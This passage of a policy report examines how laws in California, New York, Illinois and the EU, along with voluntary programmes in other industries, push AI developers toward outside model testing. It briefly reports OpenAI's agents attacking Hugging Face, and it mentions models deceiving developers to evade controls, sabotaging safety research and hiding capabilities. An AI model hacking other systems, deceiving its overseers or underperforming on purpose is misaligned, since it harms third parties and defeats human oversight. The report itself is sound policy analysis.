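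The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. The ban overlaps with the general law on deception, but a large developer can face a financial penalty for a first offence, which the FTC usually can't impose. Smaller frontier developers are covered by the ban on false statements about risk but not by the penalty clause.

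Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents get special protection. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior that it has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to whoever uses it. These protections do not cover reports to outside evaluators or journalists. They may therefore be little help to two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, who attribute their dismissals to their communications with evaluators. California's general whistleblower law still applies.

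Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that employees can bring their own suits over retaliation, and that California's law, unlike those of New York and Illinois, doesn't expressly rule out other private suits. Customers therefore have some room to argue that they can sue, though they have no clear right to do so.

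An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the audits in July 2025, to begin in 2030 so that the young auditing industry had time to grow, but the final law dropped them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that without third-party verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases, though the first public allegation of a breach concerned a much finer point.

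### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had tracked the Seoul commitments, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

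OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report released with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards are necessary only when High cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods.

Whether this was a breach depends on what the framework meant on the day of the release. If the wording could reasonably be read the way OpenAI read it, the company followed its own rules. If not, the safety report changed the framework, and a material change needs a published justification. Good faith might not excuse a breach, because the law makes an exception for honest and reasonable statements but not for failing to comply with a framework through misunderstanding it.

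No official finding or penalty over the complaint had become public by early December. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted against OpenAI over a different event, its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. He opened a formal investigation in September and then issued a subpoena, which the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. He sued on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, because it tested models it knew to be dangerous and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. These legal grounds are older and broader than SB 53's.

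*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" helps explain the gap. Stolen model weights and loss of control of a model count only if somebody is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold is very high. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that injures nobody can fall outside all four categories.

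OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Both motives are plausible, and a stricter law could be good whatever OpenAI's reasons.

### New York and Illinois

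New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large developers to implement, publish and follow a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments, which bring the act close to SB 53, on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

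New York's act differs from California's mainly in who is in charge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the New York act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules as well as enforce them. Depending on how a court reads its powers, the department may be able to specify what an adequate framework contains, whereas California's attorney general has to take a framework as the developer wrote it. New York's act offers employees less than California's because it has no whistleblower provisions.

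Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in the summer of 2026. Its rules on frameworks and transparency reports largely follow the other two laws. Unlike them, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it also requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. This duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

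The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must get access to the materials it needs. A summary and a redacted version of the audit report are due within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, a company that supplies technology to governments. The developer must also send the results to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since officials receive the report, an unfavourable audit could lead to a lawsuit even if customers ignore it.

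In these audits, the auditor will check whether the developer ran the evaluations its framework promises, but the law doesn't appear to require the auditor to run any itself. The developer also hires the auditor, as polluting factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. That arrangement had poor results in Gujarat, although the factories faced no equivalent of Illinois' rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Illinois has not adopted the parts of the Gujarat reform that ended auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audited, such as random assignment and payment from a common fund.

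### California's new rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two further bills that regulate AI auditors but leave developers free not to hire them. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations may accept a market-rate fee from the companies they assess, but not one that depends on the result. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law doesn't require anyone to engage one of these organisations or undergo an audit. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

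A developer might still want an audit because it could help in court. Under an early version of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if an approved body had certified a model before somebody was hurt, courts would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The final law only makes an audit under one of its standards relevant to such a case, not conclusive. This weakens the incentive to get an audit, but also makes it harder for a company to buy protection from a lenient auditor.

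The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out covered audits, which check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic and also promotes its products, would have to consider the second rule before carrying out a covered audit of the company. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

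California has therefore arranged to supervise auditors before requiring any frontier developer to use them. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step and that more rules were likely to follow. A court could impose outside oversight sooner. Tom's Hardware reported in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* that Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without such oversight.

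### Federal attempts to override the states

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal a state law by itself. A court would have to strike the law down, or Congress would have to override it. California's SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when Ziosi argued in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how the state implemented it would affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

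Congress might also replace the state duties with federal ones. Under the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, the federal government would license verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire them for audits (DLA Piper, 2026). Executive Order 14409 offers only a voluntary review.

The states have partly prepared for a federal law. California can let developers report incidents under federal rules instead of its own if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois applies the same idea to risk mitigation and audits. A strict federal law could therefore replace many of the state requirements without leaving a gap. But if a weak federal law overrode the states, developers would return to voluntary promises on any subject it didn't cover.

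### The European Union's code and the law behind it

Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but they must obey the AI Act. Since 2 August 2025, the act has imposed duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, though models already there before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The act lets the developer choose whether its own staff or outsiders do the testing.

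The code explains in more detail how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A signatory that follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the act, and the Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

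The code's provisions on outside testing go further than the act's. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe for that risk. They can also skip it if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. They also agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release, and not to retaliate against those who test and publish within the code's conditions. No American state law gives evaluators a comparable assurance.

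The exceptions leave room for dispute, because a developer releases new versions every few months and has an interest in describing each as similar to the last. A signatory also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as in the Seoul commitments, but it must explain them to the Commission's AI Office and go ahead with a model only if the risks meet them.

A company that doesn't sign the code must show by other adequate means that it meets the act's duties. The Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with the code's and explain the differences. It also warns that companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta can therefore decline to hire outside evaluators, but it has to persuade the Commission that its own tests are good enough.

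The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and if they are not enough to establish whether a company complies, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer must provide access, which can extend to source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A fine for breaching the act or refusing access can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

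This comes closer than any American law to a duty to let outsiders test a model, but the duty begins only when the Commission asks. The Commission will probably use the power mainly on models that are already on sale, so it doesn't replace the evaluations that UK AISI and others carry out before release.

### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

A single company can also acquire duties by negotiation. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, had investigated the plan and could have gone to court to oppose it. They agreed not to do so in return for a set of undertakings.

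On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A shareholder would therefore have difficulty arguing that the directors owed investors a faster launch. A safety and security committee of the foundation's board oversees the company's practices and can demand changes, up to halting a release. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance.

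The undertakings concern OpenAI's oversight of itself and give no outside evaluator a right to see a model. They let the committee stop a launch but don't specify when it must. If the committee learns of an alarming test result and finds the risk tolerable, the launch can go ahead. Still, OpenAI can't abolish the committee as freely as it could rewrite its safety framework, because it made the undertakings to officials who have the legal power to respond.

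### Do these laws reward vague promises?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write vague rules that are hard to break. A developer that promises 20 days of outside testing risks a penalty if it stops after 19, while a rival that promises "adequate" testing risks almost nothing. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI defended itself partly by pointing to ambiguous wording. If lawyers learn from this, the next frameworks may be less informative than the ones companies wrote voluntarily.

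Defenders of the laws can reply that they limit how vague a company can be. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover, and failing to publish a compliant one is itself a violation. A company that replaces "20 business days" with "adequate time" has to publish the change and justify it, so journalists and customers can ask what went wrong. In Illinois, an auditor who can't tell whether a company gave its testers adequate time can say so in a report that officials will read.

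This reply is stronger for promises that companies have already made than for new ones. A developer that has never given a number has nothing to retract, and it can cover a whole topic with one carefully worded sentence. The better remedy is for someone other than the developer to set a minimum. The EU code does this in part, and New York's department might do it through its rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in June 2026. He called for qualified third parties to test the most powerful models under a legal mandate, and for the government to block or reverse the release of any that failed (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). Under such a law, a company would gain little from vague promises, because its duties would no longer depend on them.

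The table shows which of the three duties each instrument places on a developer. "Own framework" means the developer must act on a bad result only to the extent that it has promised to.

| Instrument | Take part in outside evaluation? | Disclose results? | Act on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, but it must describe its approach | Yes, public summaries | Own framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | Yes, public documents | Own framework |
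| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, a yearly audit of the company from 2028; no outside model tests | Yes, including a redacted audit report | Own framework |
| California SB 813 | No | No; designated verifiers report on their methods | No |
| California AB 1405 | No | No; auditors must register | No |
| EU AI Act | Only if the Commission opens an evaluation | Yes, to the Commission | Yes, it must reduce systemic risks |
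| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | Yes, to the AI Office, with public summaries where needed | Yes, by criteria the signatory sets |
| OpenAI's undertakings, 2025 | No | Only changes to governance | A committee may halt a release but need not |

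## What makes firms comply when no law requires it?

Most outside testing of AI models will remain voluntary even after the new state laws take full effect, because none of those laws requires developers to submit models to outside testers. Other industries have used voluntary oversight for decades, with mixed results. Chemical companies that joined a voluntary programme cut their pollution no faster than companies that stayed out, but the nuclear industry's programme seems to have made American power plants safer. Comparing such programmes helps show why companies keep promises that no law enforces.

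### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's leading American trade body, created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies lost public trust because of accidents at careless ones.

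Every member of the association had to adopt the programme. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. One code required companies to keep reducing their waste, which a company could do by redesigning a factory or using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled any for this.

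King and Lenox tested the programme using the toxic-release reports that factories had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release in a given year. They then scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

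The companies that joined Responsible Care were larger and better known than those that didn't, and also dirtier than others in the same line of business. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it hadn't helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so many members could probably claim large reductions that had little to do with the programme.

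Companies may have joined the programme because they found pollution hard to cut and wanted help, which would make it look less effective than it was. To account for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used facts about a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the whole company more likely to join, but should not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana releases. If the Louisiana plant's pollution changes, the programme is the more likely cause. This reasoning fails if what Dow learns in New Jersey also helps it cut pollution in Louisiana, and the draft describes statistical checks for that problem.

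Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that, across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of decline.

King and Lenox suggest how membership in a voluntary programme might make a company less careful. Outsiders who can't measure the company's performance may take membership as a sign of good conduct and put less pressure on the company. After an accident, a member can also point to the programme as evidence that it followed accepted practice. An AI developer could use its signature on the White House accord in the same way.

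The programme seems to have worked better against accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different statistical method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Members may have tried harder to prevent accidents because a company pays for much of the damage when its factory explodes, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution.

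### ISO 14001

ISO 14001, launched in 1996, is an international standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. A facility that wants certification must review its practices, assign responsibility for environmental matters and plan how to correct problems. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limit on pollution. But certified facilities undergo an outside audit every year. Setting up a system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

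Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American facilities, 151 of which had joined a voluntary environmental certification program by the end of 2001. They estimated that certification reduced the time a facility spent in breach of air pollution rules in 2000 and 2001 by about 25 days a year, after accounting for its earlier record and its likelihood of joining. The effect was slightly smaller among facilities with perfect earlier records, which had less room to improve.

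The estimate depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. Potoski and Prakash report that certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the others, a gap of only about four days a year. They had no data on other voluntary programmes that the facilities might have joined, and those programmes could explain part of the estimated effect. The study measures compliance with the law, not pollution, so it doesn't directly contradict the findings on Responsible Care.

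Potoski and Prakash think the management system helps companies that break rules through ignorance, while the audits deter companies that would break them deliberately. They had no direct evidence for this explanation, but regulators and plant managers repeatedly told them that the audits discouraged shirking.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect its members' plants, and its assessments affect what operators pay for insurance. King and Lenox cite a 1994 study by Joseph Rees, who concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

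Rees attributed part of this success to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the commission, which could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. INPO therefore did not need the power to close a plant, because its members knew it could go to the commission, which had that power.

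INPO also had fewer members than Responsible Care, and government regulation limited competition among its members. These differences make it hard to tell how much of INPO's success came from its inspections. Rees' study covers one industry in detail and has no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the studies of chemical plants, but it describes more fully how the oversight worked.

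### Early and late joiners

Companies in the same programme can also behave very differently. In the 1990s the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry ran Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Each company set its own target and reported its progress every year. The department reviewed the reports but could not punish anyone, and companies could leave "without penalty and without being subject to remedies at law or equity". By 2000 the programme had 124 participation agreements.

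Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, compared members and non-members of a voluntary environmental agreement in a sample of 132 utilities that produced 61% of the country's electricity. Overall, members did not cut emissions significantly more than non-members. Only those that joined at the official launch in March 1995 did.

The early joiners faced more political pressure in their home states, were more visible and had closer ties to the trade association. They had also invested more in cutting pollution before the programme began, and hoped for credit under any future law. Later, companies that stayed out attracted criticism. Nine months after the launch, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. A company in that position could improve its image by joining, whether or not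 it then changed anything.

The White House AI commitments of 2023 show a similar pattern, since the first companies to sign scored higher for compliance than those that signed two months later. In both cases the early joiners may already have been doing much of what the programme required, so getting more companies to sign won't necessarily produce the same results.

The table compares the four programmes on the conditions that seem to matter most. It describes Responsible Care before the association required outside certification.

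| | Responsible Care | ISO 14001 | INPO | Climate Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | None required | Yearly audits | Inspections by peers, with a regulator behind them | Official review of companies' own reports |
| Penalty for ignoring the rules | Expulsion, never used | Little beyond the risk of failing an audit | Disclosure to the regulator | None |
| Pressure from others | Public opinion | Regulators and some corporate buyers | Insurers | State politicians and campaigners |
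| Threat of regulation | General | Members already had to obey pollution law | The regulator could close a plant | A possible limit on emissions |
| Result | No better on pollution, but fewer accidents | Less time in breach of pollution rules | Safer plants, according to Rees | Only early joiners did better |

### Outside checks

Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study, later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes rely on campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, often use third parties to check compliance, and have a forum in which members can revise the rules.

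AI developers have begun to accept outside checks, including embedded evaluators and the auditors promised in the White House accord. These checks go beyond what Responsible Care required in its first decade.

Outside checks alone may change little. Responsible Care began requiring third-party certification in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either. Both studies could have missed a small effect, but they give little reason to expect a large one.

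The trade body, now called the American Chemistry Council, says nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, that figure doesn't show whether the audits contributed.

An audit's effect probably depends on what the auditor examines. In the reformed Gujarat audits, which reduced pollution, auditors measured chimney emissions. An auditor of a management system checks whether a company follows its own procedures, and a company can follow them while polluting heavily. Auditors under the White House accord have a similar task. The record of Responsible Care suggests that developers should also let outsiders test the models and the safeguards directly.

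### Expulsion and lesser penalties

Expulsion is a weak threat if a trade association needs its members' fees and support more than they need the association. Expulsion also ends any influence the association had over the company. A programme can use milder penalties first, such as warning the company privately, criticising it in front of other chief executives or publishing its name. The chemical association relied mainly on embarrassment at meetings, a much milder penalty than INPO used when it showed its findings to the nuclear regulator.

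The AI pledges have no procedure for any of these steps. Anthropic remained a party to the Seoul commitments after dropping its pledge to pause training, and no body had the power to rule on whether this broke the commitments. The accord's signatories are to meet regularly to discuss standards, so their executives could question a company that had fallen behind. Public scorecards embarrass companies, but a developer can ignore a failing grade without being removed from any scheme.

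King and Lenox note that competition law also often restricts how far American companies can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. Six AI developers that agreed to cut off a seventh from shared services could face a similar objection, even if safety were their real motive. A government or an independent body can impose the penalty more easily. The companies could agree in advance that their auditors will report serious breaches to a named official, which would copy INPO's most useful feature without requiring competitors to punish each other.

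### Buyers

Corporate customers helped spread ISO 14001. Ford required its suppliers to obtain certification, so a supplier that refused risked losing a large customer. Ford could ask for the certificate instead of inspecting each factory itself.

The US government could make testing a condition of selling AI models to federal agencies. The US centre works with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government. The GSA could, for example, refuse to buy a model unless an approved evaluator had tested it for 20 business days and confirmed that the version on sale was the one tested. A developer could still decline testing, but it would lose federal customers. Smaller buyers could then copy the requirement into their own contracts.

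The White House accord contains no such condition, so a signatory that dismissed its auditor would not automatically lose any federal business. Even a purchasing rule would do little to influence a developer that earned most of its revenue from private customers, or one whose model the government badly wanted.

The US government has used its position as a customer against an AI developer, though not to enforce evaluations. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence contracts, in a dispute over how the military could use its models. The dispute was not about Anthropic's testing, and the company received the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. A rival would learn from this that disagreeing with the Pentagon is dangerous, but nothing about the value of good evaluations.

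This kind of power can even undermine voluntary testing. A developer may hesitate to give officials an unreleased model if it fears that another part of the government will use the test results against it in an unrelated dispute. Published purchasing rules that applied equally to every supplier would reduce that fear.

### Insurers and investors

Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a direct interest in finding out whether their customers are careful. They can charge a nuclear operator more if the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gives it a poor assessment, so operators have a reason to do well in inspections even when the public never sees the results.

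None of the public pledges requires AI developers to insure against the harm their models cause. Insurers would also struggle to set a premium. They can estimate the cost of a data breach from thousands of earlier ones, but there are few precedents for an AI agent breaking into another company, and none for the catastrophes that safety frameworks describe. They might still charge less to developers that accept longer tests, and they could insist on seeing results that customers never see.

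Investors currently have more influence, especially over companies that want to sell shares. Anthropic risks a lawsuit if its share-offering documents contain false statements, which gives it a strong reason to describe its evaluations accurately but a weaker reason to do more of them.

Shareholders may also want a model released sooner, since they gain from early sales while other people bear much of the risk. OpenAI's undertakings to California and Delaware address this conflict by requiring directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests on questions of safety and security. Two state governments thought it necessary to limit investors' influence, which suggests that investors can't be relied on for restraint.

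### Shared harm

Companies have a reason to watch one another if the public blames all of them for one company's failure. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Companies therefore share an interest in good conduct, but each is also tempted to let the others pay for it.

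After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, federal investigators looked into several AI companies, and in September six developers signed the accord. The attack therefore led to new obligations, or at least new promises, for companies whose models had no part in it.

Harm to one AI firm does not always spread to its competitors. When the Commerce Department acted against Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic suspended its models while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained on sale. Competitors can gain customers when this happens. Amazon, which both competes with Anthropic and invests in it, supplied the test results behind the order. Rivals can be effective inspectors because they have the expertise and a motive to look for faults, but that motive is also a reason for officials to check their findings independently.

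Shared blame can also lead an industry to protect its image instead of the public. King and Lenox observe that fishermen who deplete a shared stock lose their own catch, whereas pollution hurt chemical companies mainly by damaging their reputation. The companies could repair that reputation by reducing pollution or by persuading people that they had. AI companies have the same choice, so a joint promise made after a scandal is weak evidence that their conduct has changed.

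### The threat of regulation

The electricity industry helped create Climate Challenge because it feared a limit on carbon emissions. In Germany, the main industry associations promised in 1995 to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% from their 1990 level by 2005, and the government signalled that it would hold back an energy tax in return. Such a bargain works only if companies believe that the government will regulate them if they fail but not if they succeed.

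Delmas and Terlaak (2002), in *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements*, compared agreements between companies and regulators in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France. They found that both sides carried out their agreements when the regulator could credibly commit to the agreement's goals. This was harder where power was divided among many institutions and outsiders had many ways to influence policy, as in the United States.

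In early May 2026, just before the US centre announced its second round of testing agreements, press reports said that the administration was considering mandatory review of new models. The reports may have made the companies more willing to cooperate, but the timing is poor evidence of this, since the two sides had presumably been negotiating for some time. The executive order of 2 June kept review voluntary, which gave developers less reason to fear a general requirement.

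Developers soon had more reason to fear decisions about particular models. Ten days after signing the order, the administration restricted access to Fable 5, and later that month it limited the launch of GPT-5.6. These actions show that the federal government can impose heavy costs on a developer without a new law. But they are badly designed as an incentive to test. Government and private testers had tried to break Fable's safeguards before its launch, and Anthropic still had to suspend the model. A company that can't tell what conduct would protect it from such restrictions will try to stay on good terms with officials, which may not involve better testing.

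The states have made a clearer threat by passing laws, but President Trump has told federal agencies to challenge those he considers too burdensome. A developer deciding in 2026 how much to spend on evaluation therefore has to guess whether the states, Congress or the White House will prevail. If it expects Congress to replace the state laws with a weak federal one, it has less reason to prepare for them.

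The threat is more credible in Europe, where the European Commission can already evaluate a model itself and order it off the market. A developer that gives the Commission convincing results from independent testers may avoid some of that scrutiny. This arrangement is the closest AI evaluation comes to INPO's relationship with the nuclear regulator, although the similarity depends on how readily the Commission uses its powers.

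### Pressure from staff

AI developers depend on a small number of researchers whom rivals would gladly hire, so their staff have unusual bargaining power. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They acted together, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Altman returned within days, but the employees were trying to reinstate him, not to enforce a safety promise.

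Staff have had less success influencing companies on safety. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that the company was putting products ahead of safety. The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies not to punish people who raised concerns about risk. Leike's public resignation and the letter both gave outsiders information about conditions inside the companies. But a resignation also removes someone who might have objected to the next decision, and a letter from a few employees is easier to ignore than one from nearly all of them.

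Employees' convictions are not a reliable safeguard, since some Anthropic staff had vouched for the company's promise to pause training and Anthropic still dropped it. Staff pressure would be more reliable if employees could speak freely to evaluators, who could then check their claims and publish them without naming anyone.

### Where the analogies fail

Federal law required both members and non-members of Responsible Care to report their toxic releases, which allowed King and Lenox to show that the program was failing. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent data. Developers report different tests, on different versions of their models, under different conditions, so a researcher would struggle to show that signatories of the accord were safer than other companies.

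ISO 14001's success would also be hard to repeat in AI. It helped companies comply with detailed pollution rules that regulators already enforced, and Potoski and Prakash do not claim that it would work if those rules were weaker. Few laws set a required level of safety for AI models, so a developer could have an excellent management system and still use it to meet a standard that it had set too low.

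Nuclear operators could share what they learned from a fault without helping a rival take their customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and a month's delay can matter a great deal. A nuclear plant also runs for decades, so inspectors can return to see whether the operator has fixed a problem. AI developers release new models every few months, and an evaluator who returns may find that the developer has already replaced the model.

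The worst dangers from AI are more like industrial accidents than routine pollution, and Responsible Care seems to have done some good in preventing accidents. That is a reason for modest optimism about voluntary programmes. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had 14 years of records from nearly 3,000 plants. If an AI catastrophe may happen only once, companies and their evaluators cannot wait for accident figures to judge whether a programme works.

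## What is left when a developer withdraws?

Utilities could leave Climate Challenge without penalty, and AI developers seem to have the same freedom. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* states that companies can withdraw from the US centre's agreements at any time, although the agreements are secret. By early December 2026, no developer was publicly known to have formally left one. A developer can also withdraw in part, by withholding one model, restricting what testers may do or suspending tests. Anthropic did all three between July and September 2026.

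### Four forms of withdrawal

| Form | Known case | Can outsiders detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving an agreement openly | None | Yes, because the developer announces it |
| Skipping one model | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Only if somebody discloses it |
| Narrowing access | Anthropic's new conditions for cyber testers, August 2026 | Only if the developer or evaluator publishes the terms |
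| Suspending tests | Anthropic's halt to cyber evaluations, July 2026 | Only if somebody discloses it, and a short pause may go unnoticed |

A developer could also leave an agreement quietly, and outsiders would struggle to notice. In June 2026, Hindustan Times reported that White House officials had told the US centre to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Nothing suggests that the three companies had left, so an announcement can disappear while the agreement continues. An announcement could also stay online after a company stopped sending models.

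### The model that UK AISI did not get

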